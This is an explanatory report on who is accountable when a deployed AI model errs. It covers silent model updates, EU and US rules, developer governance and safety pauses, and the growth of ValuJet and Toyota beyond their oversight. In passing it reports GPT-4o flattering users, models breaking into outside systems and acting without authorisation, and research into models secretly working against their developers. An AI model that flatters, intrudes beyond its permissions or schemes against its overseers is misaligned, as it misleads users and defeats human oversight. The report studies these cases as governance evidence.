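The high average for use policies partly reflects the credit every company earned for publishing its rules. Only two of the five indicators concern enforcement, one on methods and one on statistics. Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI described enforcement in much less detail for its o3 model than it had for GPT-4. The impact indicators don't measure how many people a model has harmed, so a hospital would learn little about a model's dosing errors even from a perfect score.

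One result supports the argument for deployers. Developers that sell mainly to businesses scored, on average, more than twice as high as those that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of the model's risks. The evidence is weak because the sample included only four developers that sell mainly to businesses, and one of them, Amazon, scored just 39.

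Developers can also lack information about how their customers use their models. IBM and Writer, which both sell to businesses, disclosed that their customers don't tell them how much they use the models or for what. The index gives credit to a developer that admits such a gap and names who holds the information, so a high score for usage data can mean that the developer disclosed that it didn't have the data.

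### Changes that deployers don't hear about

A hospital that has tested an AI assistant needs to know if the assistant later changes. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines whether companies give customers enough information to find out. It defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users experience and is made without public notice. The company may have retrained the model or changed a safety classifier, the model's standing instructions, or the system that decides which model answers which question.

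Researchers scored nine developers on 29 questions, worth at most 37 points in total, and used a shorter list to assess seven companies that host models. One researcher assigned the scores from public documents and ordinary API access, then a co-author checked whether the evidence supported them. The developers averaged 44.4% of the maximum, with OpenAI highest at 23 points and Meta lowest at 8.

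All nine developers gave their models version labels, and seven published safety measurements. But only Anthropic named the exact version it had tested, and some of its results came from other internal versions. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one in the safety report. Eight kept a public record of changes, but fewer than half recorded changes to the behaviour of an existing version, and only two flagged changes that affected safety.

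A model's name can stay the same while the model behind it changes. Over 19 months, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases. The same model can also differ between sellers. Microsoft, for example, adds content filters by default to the OpenAI models it hosts. Two hospitals that both think they are using GPT-5 may therefore get different answers.

Abraham and Bucknall measured disclosure, not how often companies change their models, so a low score doesn't prove that a developer makes many silent updates. Developers also have good reason to withhold some details, because a full description of a new classifier could help people evade it, but they could still announce that something had changed. Replicate, one of the hosting companies, gives each version an identifier computed from its contents, so customers can check later that they are getting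 the same version.

Abraham and Bucknall propose three rules to replace vague duties to disclose "material" changes. A large shift in a model's capabilities or refusals would require new safety tests. If the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts drifted too far, the developer would have to update its documentation. Any change to the surrounding components, such as the classifiers, would go into a public log. Abraham and Bucknall do not specify the thresholds, and a developer could tune its model to keep its answers to the fixed prompts stable while its other answers drifted. Of the three rules, the log would probably help a hospital using the model most, because it would show when the hospital should repeat its own tests.

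Independent testers could do some of this work for hospitals that can't. But six of the nine developers have terms that restrict or might restrict benchmarking, usually by banning use of the service to build competing products. A hospital checking its own assistant is unlikely to violate such a ban, but an organisation that tests models for many hospitals might hesitate.

### The chain of duties in the EU

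The EU's AI Act assigns duties to each company along the supply chain. For an assistant that suggests doses inside a hospital's records software, the company that trained the underlying model is the model provider, the software company that built the assistant is the system provider, and the hospital is the deployer. Such an assistant would probably count as a medical device and, under the Act, as a high-risk system.

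| Party | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Document the model and inform companies that build on it; for the most capable models, also assess severe risks and report serious incidents | Since 2 August 2025 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, test the system, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
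| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, keep logs and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities | The same dates |

The high-risk duties were due in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review. So for now the Act binds the developer more than the two organisations closest to the patient, which is nearly the reverse of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Medical device and data protection law still apply.

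A deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a hospital that set up a general chatbot to sort emergency patients would take on the system provider's duties, because it would have changed the chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one.

The chatbot's original provider would normally have to provide information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A company can therefore limit its obligations by writing a restrictive policy, even if it knows that hospitals ignore the policy. A customer can also become a model provider by training the model further, but the European Commission's guidance sets the usual threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original model, which few hospitals will come near.

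The EU AI Act's rules on incidents fit general-purpose models badly. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that legislators wrote the Act for systems with a specific purpose and added the sections on models after ChatGPT appeared. They didn't adapt the definition of a serious incident, which covers an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to outcomes like death or serious harm to someone's health. A wrong dose given in a hospital could easily qualify, but the model's developer may know nothing about the hospital and would still have to work out whether its model had indirectly caused the injury.

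The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents involving the most capable models. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. If a hospital uses a software company's product built on the model, it has to report a serious incident to the company and the authorities. But the Act doesn't separately require the hospital to tell the developer, so the developer's deadline may never start.

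The Code also doesn't bind every company. Wan and colleagues counted seven full signatories among the 13 companies they studied, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta had not signed. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, but has to show compliance another way.

### American agencies and state laws

The United States has no single law that covers a model from its development to its use in, for example, a hospital. Agencies apply the laws they already enforce, such as those on medical devices, lending and employment. An agency that specializes in lending can judge a bad loan decision better than a general AI regulator could. But sector agencies usually have authority over the bank or the finished product, and may have none over the company that trained the model.

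States have begun to regulate developers directly. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

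These laws mainly address catastrophes. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Like the developers' own frameworks, that definition would probably exclude 60 wrong doses spread across 60 hospitals.

The states have done less about audits. California requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but doesn't require them to use any. New York City requires an annual independent bias audit when employers use certain automated hiring tools. Lucas Wright and colleagues reported in 2024 that only 18 of the 391 employers they checked had published one. Some of the others may not have needed an audit, but outsiders couldn't tell which, because employers largely decided for themselves whether the law covered them.

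The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) comes closest to a national regulator for developers, because it can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots, particularly for children. A year later an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI laboratories. In such inquiries, the FTC can force a developer to hand over records that its customers would never see. But the inquiries cover particular past conduct and don't give hospitals a place to report errors. The FTC also has little authority over banks or non-profit organisations, which include many hospitals.

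### Who answers for a wrong dose

Suppose the assistant in the records software drafts the kidney patient's hospital discharge letter and lists a painkiller at an ordinary dose, which is dangerous for her. A doctor at the end of a long shift signs the letter. Ten days later, she is back in hospital with worse kidney function.

The hospital can answer that its doctor approved the letter and that it bought the assistant from a reputable company. The doctor can point out that the dose was already filled in, and that the hospital had introduced the assistant to save her the time she would have needed to check the dose.

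The software company's contract makes clinicians responsible for verifying every draft. Its own tests in March also found no such error, and the company doesn't know whether the model has changed since. The developer's usage policy requires professional review of medical advice, and a professional reviewed the letter. The developer has no copy of the letter to examine because of a zero data retention agreement.

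Regulators may also consider the case outside their remit. The medical device authority might regard an assistant that drafts letters as office software, and an AI regulator might leave the case to the health service.

All of these statements could be true, and a court could still divide the blame, which would give each party a financial reason to be more careful. But a lawsuit takes years and concerns one patient. In the meantime, nobody has the job of finding out whether the assistant is making the same mistake in other hospitals. In ASTP's survey, three-quarters of hospitals named several entities as accountable for evaluating predictive AI. Several entities may catch more errors than one, or each may assume another has checked.

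The parties could settle much of this in advance. The software company could record which version of the model wrote each letter, and the contract could name one party to investigate any suspected error and require the others to help. Smaller hospitals may not be able to negotiate such terms, so a regulator might have to make those terms mandatory.

### A body that could see across sectors

If the same model fails in the same way at a hospital and a bank, even a thorough investigation by the hospital would miss the failures at the bank. A health agency and a banking regulator would each see only a few odd cases. A body that received reports from both sectors could notice that the cases began in the same week and involved the same model.

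Public records don't capture AI failures well. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such failures, takes its cases from news reports, so it includes only what journalists find interesting. Errors such as a footnote missing from a loan summary seldom make the news, so the database probably misses most of them.

An AI oversight body could be modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in aviation, rail and other kinds of transport and recommends changes, but leaves the rules to other agencies. The AI body could collect reports from hospitals and banks, require developers to supply version histories and usage figures, and warn the agencies responsible for each sector. It would need the usage figures to work out how common an error is, since 50 reports of wrong doses in 100,000 letters is a rate 1,000 times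 higher than 50 in 100 million.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose having a single regulator for everything. They prefer several, ideally in competition, so that one agency's mistake doesn't affect everyone. This is a serious objection to a body that would license models or decide how hospitals may use them, but a much weaker one to a body that only collects and investigates reports. They also include early warning systems and compulsory reporting of harm among the measures they think would help however AI develops.

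A reporting body would have practical problems too. Companies might protect themselves by reporting everything, as they might under a duty to report users to the police. Reports about patients and borrowers contain confidential information, so thieves would try to steal them and lawyers would try to obtain them. The body's staff would also need to know enough about medicine and banking to recognise a pattern. Developers have the same difficulty, but the body could borrow experts from the sector agencies.

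The hardest problem to solve is that nobody can report an error they haven't noticed. If the doctor believes the patient's kidneys failed because of her illness, the case will never reach the new body. Some hospitals would have to check a random sample of letters against patients' records, including those nobody had complained about, and someone would have to pay them to do it.

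## Who inside a developer can restrict or withdraw a model

If a hospital reports that a model keeps suggesting a dangerous dose, someone at the developer has to decide what to do. Governance is the authority to refuse a customer, limit a feature, withdraw a product or delay a release, together with the information and independence to use that authority. An engineer who needs the sales director's agreement to switch off a feature may have the information but lacks the independence. A board member who can dismiss the chief executive, but hears about problems only from him, has authority but little information or independence.

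### Control of Anthropic

Anthropic's managers make most of these decisions. Under the company's 2025 scaling policy (its frontier safety framework), Amodei and an executive called the responsible scaling officer decided whether a new model was safe enough to release, and shared their decision with the board.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, used Anthropic's prospectus to work out who controls the company. The founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many shares the company sells to the public. Google and Amazon, two of its largest investors, hold nonvoting shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with no financial stake in the company, elects directors who are to make up a majority of the board, but the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run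 the company until enough of them leave for the trust to take over.

The founders have the most authority and information, but their wealth depends on the company. The trust is more independent, but it has less power and relies on the company for much of what it knows. Mowshowitz thinks it looks designed for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. One member is Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, whose appointment Anthropic announced in 2026. He knows a great deal about how trouble spreads between banks, but he would rely on others to tell him about a specific fault, such as Claude leaving footnotes out of loan summaries.

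Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against its mission of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors could value the shares less as a result. The duty gives directors a legal defence if they delay a profitable release, but it doesn't require them to delay. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, so an injured patient could not.

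### Control of OpenAI, Google and Meta

A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled OpenAI's business since a reorganisation in October 2025. It appoints and can remove the company's directors. Under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the foundation's safety and security committee can require safeguards for a release or stop it, even if the company's own rules would allow the release. On safety questions, the directors must consider the mission and disregard shareholders' profits.

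Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a group of staff advised the company's leaders on whether safeguards were sufficient. The leaders then decided, and the safety committee could reverse their decision.

These formal powers are stronger than those of Anthropic's trust. But when OpenAI reorganised, all but one of the foundation's board members also sat on the company's board, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The exception was the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

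A board with the legal authority to make a decision may still be unable to enforce it. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and the company reinstated him within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. A safety committee that ordered an unpopular withdrawal of a model might face the same revolt unless it could persuade the staff that it was right.

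Google and Meta have simpler arrangements, with no outside trust or foundation that can replace their directors. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, holds a majority of its shareholder votes, and Google's two founders together hold a majority at its parent company, Alphabet. Zuckerberg can stop a model as quickly as anyone in the industry, and nobody else at Meta can do so if he objects.

### The GPT-4o update

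In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI published a frank account of the mistake. The new version had done well on the company's standard tests, and users in a trial had liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and launched it because the test and trial results were good. The company promised that concerns about behaviour could block future launches even when such results were good.

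The withdrawal shows that OpenAI can act within days when the model runs on its own servers and the problem is obvious. Users had been posting absurd examples of the flattery all weekend. A wrong dose is much harder to spot, and the people inside the company best placed to notice it might be in the same position as those testers, with their professional unease weighed against good scores.

A popular model is harder to withdraw. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. Some users had grown attached to GPT-4o, and that attachment was one of the reasons for concern about the model.

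### A dropped pledge and a series of pauses

From 2023, Anthropic's scaling policy included a promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The company dropped the promise in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. That may well be true, but the new policy makes a pause depend on what rivals are doing, and the change shows how weakly a promise binds a company that can rewrite it.

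Both firms stopped some of their work later that year anyway. That summer, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' computer systems, mostly during tests. The companies then announced the following decisions.

| Announced in 2026 | Company | What it stopped or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
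| August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and some higher-risk training | Several weeks for the training |
| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it was confident in added safeguards |
| September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date given |
| November | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks |

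OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest evidence that safety staff can affect a commercial decision. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI halted the release because its researchers worried about the model's unauthorised behaviour. The company gave up a flagship product while preparing to sell shares to the public. But the researchers and managers apparently agreed in the end, so the case doesn't show what would happen if the safety committee had to overrule the managers.

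### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company wanted time to protect its model weights from theft and to bring its models' behaviour closer to human values. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

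The second group of transfers is about 2% of the 5,300 people Anthropic employed in September. That understates the change, because engineers who build new models are scarcer than most employees and the company loses the other work they would have done. Amodei also argued that six weeks is a long time when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Safety work is exempt. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

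*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the software blog Tech Trenches, makes a good case for scepticism about Anthropic's claimed delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see training begin, and Anthropic decides when its safeguards are ready. Its October prospectus had already listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors. The company also released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models ten days before its shares went on sale. The blog's author still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus could have legal consequences.

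Some evidence also suggests that Anthropic accepts larger sacrifices. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei claims that Anthropic has given up revenue or part of its lead "at many points" for its mission. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the company sometimes does the right thing when it requires a sacrifice, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to.

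Amodei also writes that if Anthropic came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop". Under the present share structure, the founders would have the decisive say in whether that point had come. This weakens the promise, because the people who made it would also judge whether to keep it. Others already think that point has come. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argues that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible while governments seek an international agreement.

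### Decisions about particular fields

All five decisions in the table concerned the training, testing or release of the most capable models, not a model's summaries of loans or its advice about medicines. A hospital could have kept using the same faulty assistant while all five decisions were made.

Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic is holding back the general release of some newer models until its misuse classifiers improve. This is the closest example of a developer withholding a model because it can't yet monitor its use well enough, but misuse classifiers won't detect errors such as a wrong drug dose. Anthropic also refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in autonomous weapons, partly because it doubted the model's reliability, though it had no way to monitor compliance. OpenAI's shelved erotic mode is another partial case, since its age checks let too many minors through.

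A few companies have restricted a product in an ordinary field after something went wrong. In January 2026 Google removed its AI-written search summaries for some questions about liver tests after The Guardian reported that they could mislead patients. In November 2025 Google took Gemma, a model for software developers, off one of its websites after a senator complained that the model had invented a criminal accusation against her. Google said it had never meant people to use Gemma for factual questions. The same month, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbot characters after families sued.

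In each of these cases, the company withdrew part of the product after outsiders raised the problem. None had held its product back for lack of doctors or people who understood teenagers. Developers have little reason to announce that they decided not to enter a market, so they may hold back more often than the public record shows. But a developer that said openly "we don't yet know enough about lending to sell this to banks" would be unusual.

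One reason is that the people who can stop a release don't routinely receive the information that would lead them to do so for this purpose. Under frontier safety frameworks, they are told when a model may help someone make a biological weapon, but no comparable rule requires anyone to tell the board when a model starts to miss asthma attacks. The decision about the bank's footnotes would probably stay with a product manager who has a sales target.

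### Commercial pressure

Anthropic's prospectus gives investors reasons to expect such pressure. According to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News, the company warns that its models may outpace its safeguards and discloses that it depends on a small number of customers, including SpaceX and Microsoft, and on certain distribution channels for a large part of its revenue. Refusing one of those customers would cost Anthropic much more than closing a fraudster's account. Tech Trenches quotes another risk factor, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

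Anthropic has also agreed to spend about $450 billion on cloud computing over seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel, according to the Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi. That averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year, while its revenue in the twelve months to September 2026 was $35 billion. Its revenue therefore has to grow a great deal to cover these bills, and it must pay for much of the computing power whether or not customers use it.

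However, the company had nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and raised another $81 billion by selling shares in November, so it can afford to lose a few months of sales from one product. The pressure comes more from the fear of falling behind. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* gives a small example from OpenAI, whose researchers set a model to work on a famous mathematical problem after seeing rumours that Anthropic had already solved it.

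Insurers often restrain companies that take large risks by inspecting them and charging more for dangerous practices. But Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that the insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS that the company is asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety, which he called "a governance issue". The filing is better evidence of the company's incentives than of how its managers respond to them.

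Developers can reasonably reply that revenue pays for safety. A company with no customers couldn't have moved more than 100 engineers to security work and would have little influence over its rivals. Amodei calls this influence a "race to the top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens, but points out that a company trying to lead on safety by having the best models also pushes everyone else to build faster.

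Customers may also demand reliability. Anthropic markets itself to businesses partly on its care about safety, and a bank that finds errors in its loan summaries can switch to another developer. But this pressure applies only to faults that customers notice, and a bank may not notice a missing footnote. A bank also has no commercial reason to complain about harm to others, such as the people who receive a fraud ring's letters. Revenue therefore gives developers a reason to fix the errors that customers catch, and the money to look for others if managers choose to.

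### Embedded evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

The first team of outside evaluators came from METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by mid-October six METR employees had Anthropic computers, office space and about the same access as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can object to these publicly without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also requires evaluators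 to be independent, including by holding no shares in the company.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs approval to publish. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic later became more open. Both companies choose their own evaluators, unlike banks, which can't choose their supervisors.

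The team's small size is another problem. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, or nearly 900 for each evaluator. Still, a few people who know where to look can find a serious lapse without following everyone's work. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

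OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other groups on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at the company for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it. OpenAI can't remove a finding from the groups' reports just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of groups but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

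These evaluators could tell the public if a developer broke a promise to pause, which would answer part of Tech Trenches' complaint. They are much less likely to find the kidney patient's wrong dose, because METR can't see Anthropic's customer data, for good privacy reasons, and Apollo is studying a different danger. Evaluators can publish what they find before a release, but the developer's managers decide whether to go ahead.

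### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent committee of directors. The committee must receive the auditors' reports and make sure the company fixes the problems the auditors find, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

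The committee is the most useful part for governance because it would give evaluators someone to report to other than the managers whose work they had criticised. It would also make it harder for directors to claim that they hadn't been told. At Meta, though, the committee's members would depend on Zuckerberg's votes for their seats.

The accord is one page long and voluntary. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a light approach that the president called "self-policing". The accord creates no common auditor and sets no testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so one company could commission a thorough investigation and another a brief review, and both could say they had complied. It names dangers in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemistry, as well as models that break into computer systems, so a company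 could meet all four commitments without asking whether its model was safe to use in a hospital.

Amodei accepts that voluntary measures aren't enough, because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public. He has proposed a law that would let regulators block the release of a frontier model, or even its training, a power that now belongs only to people inside the company. But the tests he proposes cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, so the kidney patient would still depend on somebody at the developer deciding that her case mattered.

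## Organisations that grew faster than their oversight

A developer has to hire and train the people who would recognise that the kidney patient's case matters, and that takes longer than signing up customers. The economist Edith Penrose explained why in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959). Managers work as a team, she argued, and a newcomer becomes fully useful only after working in that team for some time. Even a talented outsider doesn't yet know how the firm works, so the existing managers have to teach her while they also plan the expansion and run the business.

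Their time therefore limits how much a firm can grow well in any one period. Once the newcomers have settled in, they can train others and the firm can expand again, so the limit is on the speed of growth, not the firm's eventual size. A firm can grow faster than this, but people who don't yet know the work or each other will run more and more of the business, and run it less well.

Suppose a developer has 100 experienced reviewers, and training a newcomer takes a quarter of one reviewer's time for a year. If each reviewer trains one newcomer, the company gets only 75 reviewers' worth of work that year, but has 200 reviewers afterwards. If each trained four, they would have no time left to review. Anthropic's number of large customers grew twelvefold in one year, while a review team that doubles every year would need more than three and a half years to grow that much.

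Penrose was writing about how firms expand, not about safety, but investigators and courts have since examined several organisations that grew faster than their ability to prevent accidents, violence or crime.

### ValuJet and its contractors

ValuJet, a low-fare airline based in Atlanta, began flying in October 1993 with two aircraft. It had 22 by the end of 1994 and 52 by May 1996, according to *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997), the National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash of one of them. The executive who took over operations in 1994 told investigators that he had found "lots of sloppiness due to rapid growth". Early in 1995 he and the company's president decided to add no more than 18 to 21 aircraft a year, but the fleet grew by 26 that year.

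ValuJet did only light maintenance itself. It had contracts with 21 outside facilities, three of which could do the heaviest work. One of those three, SabreTech in Miami, relied on temporary workers. In early 1996, 587 people worked on three ValuJet aircraft there, and three-quarters of them came from outside agencies. About a third of the agency workers had a mechanic's licence, compared with two-thirds of SabreTech's own staff. The rules didn't require every worker to have a licence, but somebody had to make sure the unlicensed workers knew what they were doing. ValuJet had three representatives on site, two of them contractors themselves, and its agreement with SabreTech barred them from supervising SabreTech's workers.

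The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, also focused on the airline rather than the contractor. It carried out 1,471 maintenance-related inspections of ValuJet before the crash, but none of the inspectors responsible for overseeing ValuJet's maintenance completed one at SabreTech. One of them went there in January 1996 but left after about three hours to deal with a problem elsewhere. A different inspector visited SabreTech every week or so, but he was also responsible for 20 other repair stations and several aircraft operators. The FAA's records system didn't reliably pass findings from inspectors like him to those overseeing the airline.

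The FAA had plenty of warnings before the crash. The head of its Atlanta office asked for more inspectors, but his superiors refused because their staffing formula, which didn't account for rapid growth, showed that the office might already have too many. The inspector in charge of ValuJet's flight operations was borrowing colleagues to test about 40 new pilots a month, but he later testified, "I had no right to step in and request that they be slowed." On 14 February 1996, analysts at FAA headquarters recommended considering whether ValuJet should have to requalify for its licence, but the Atlanta office didn't see their report until after the crash.

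Two weeks later the FAA told ValuJet that it appeared not to have "a structure in place to handle your rapid growth", and stopped the airline from expanding. The NTSB concluded that by then ValuJet had outgrown its ability to oversee its maintenance.

SabreTech's workers removed old oxygen generators from ValuJet aircraft. These devices make oxygen through a chemical reaction that gives off intense heat. The workers didn't fit the safety caps that prevent accidental firing, and they attached the wrong tags. ValuJet had trained its own loading staff to recognise hazardous cargo, but neither company had trained SabreTech's workers to do so. On 11 May 1996 the generators caught fire in the hold of a ValuJet passenger flight, which crashed in the Everglades and killed all 110 people on board.

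ValuJet stopped flying in June and agreed to pay the FAA $2 million. The FAA let it resume flights in September with up to nine aircraft of one configuration, down from 51 aircraft of 11 configurations, and with far fewer contractors. In Ashby's terms, the FAA made ValuJet reduce the number of disturbances it had to handle. Congress also ended the FAA's duty to promote the industry it regulated.

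ValuJet's growth was only part of the cause of the crash. The safety board also blamed the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in such cargo holds. The board had recommended both in 1988 and believed they would probably have prevented the crash, according to the Los Angeles Times (1997). An early draft by the board's staff had named the failings of the FAA and SabreTech, but not those of ValuJet, as the probable causes. Even so, FAA head David Hinson told Congress that "the extraordinarily rapid growth of this airline created problems" that his agency should have dealt with sooner, according to Aerossurance's *ValuJet Flight 592*.

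### Toyota's recalls

Toyota was an old company with a reputation for quality when it overtook General Motors as the world's largest carmaker in 2008. Two years later its president, Akio Toyoda, apologised to Congress for a series of safety defects. Toyoda (2010), in *Prepared Testimony of Akio Toyoda*, said that Toyota had traditionally put safety first, quality second and volume third, but that these priorities "became confused". His explanation closely matches Penrose's argument, because he said the company had pursued growth faster than it could "develop our people and our organization".

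Toyota's cars could accelerate unexpectedly if a floor mat trapped the accelerator pedal or the pedal itself stuck. The company's weakness was how it handled drivers' complaints. One division in Japan decided on all recalls, including those of cars driven in California. *A Road Forward* (Toyota North American Quality Advisory Panel, 2011), a report by outside experts whom Toyota appointed, found that the company had centralised control too much and needed to take outside criticism as seriously as problems its own staff raised. According to the Los Angeles Times (2011), the panel also found that Toyota had come to regard American safety regulators as adversaries.

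American regulators had investigated complaints of sudden acceleration several times, and Toyota had carried out some smaller recalls. Then, in 2009, a family of four died in a crash near San Diego that investigators linked to an ill-fitting floor mat. By the time Toyoda testified, the company had recalled more than five million vehicles, and the worldwide total eventually passed ten million. Government engineers, including a team from NASA, ran tests and found no fault in the cars' electronics or software.

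Toyoda promised to give each region a say in recalls, appoint an executive for product safety in the United States and ensure that customers' complaints reached senior managers. He didn't mention that the company had also concealed safety problems. In late 2009 Toyota had told the public that its floor-mat recall dealt with the root cause, although its own tests showed that some cars it hadn't recalled were just as vulnerable, according to admissions quoted by IEEE Spectrum. Employees had also hidden the sticking pedals from the regulator. Toyota admitted misleading consumers and paid $1.2 billion in an agreement that let it avoid prosecution (U.S. Department of Justice, *Toyota Motor Corporation*, 2014). It also had to accept an independent monitor for three years, whose tasks included checking that accident reports reached Toyota's engineers.

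This makes Toyota a weaker example of overstretched oversight than Toyoda's testimony suggests. Toyota knew enough about some of its defects to act sooner, but its managers chose not to, and more trained staff wouldn't necessarily have made the company honest. Growing too fast is also an easier fault to admit than hiding a defect. The panel also thought that the root causes "go beyond the issue of growth".

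### Facebook in Myanmar

Very few people in Myanmar had internet access before 2014, when foreign phone companies arrived and the price of a SIM card fell from hundreds of dollars to about $1.50. By 2018 about 18 million people there used Facebook, and many of them saw little difference between Facebook and the internet. Facebook gained these users without needing to open an office in the country.

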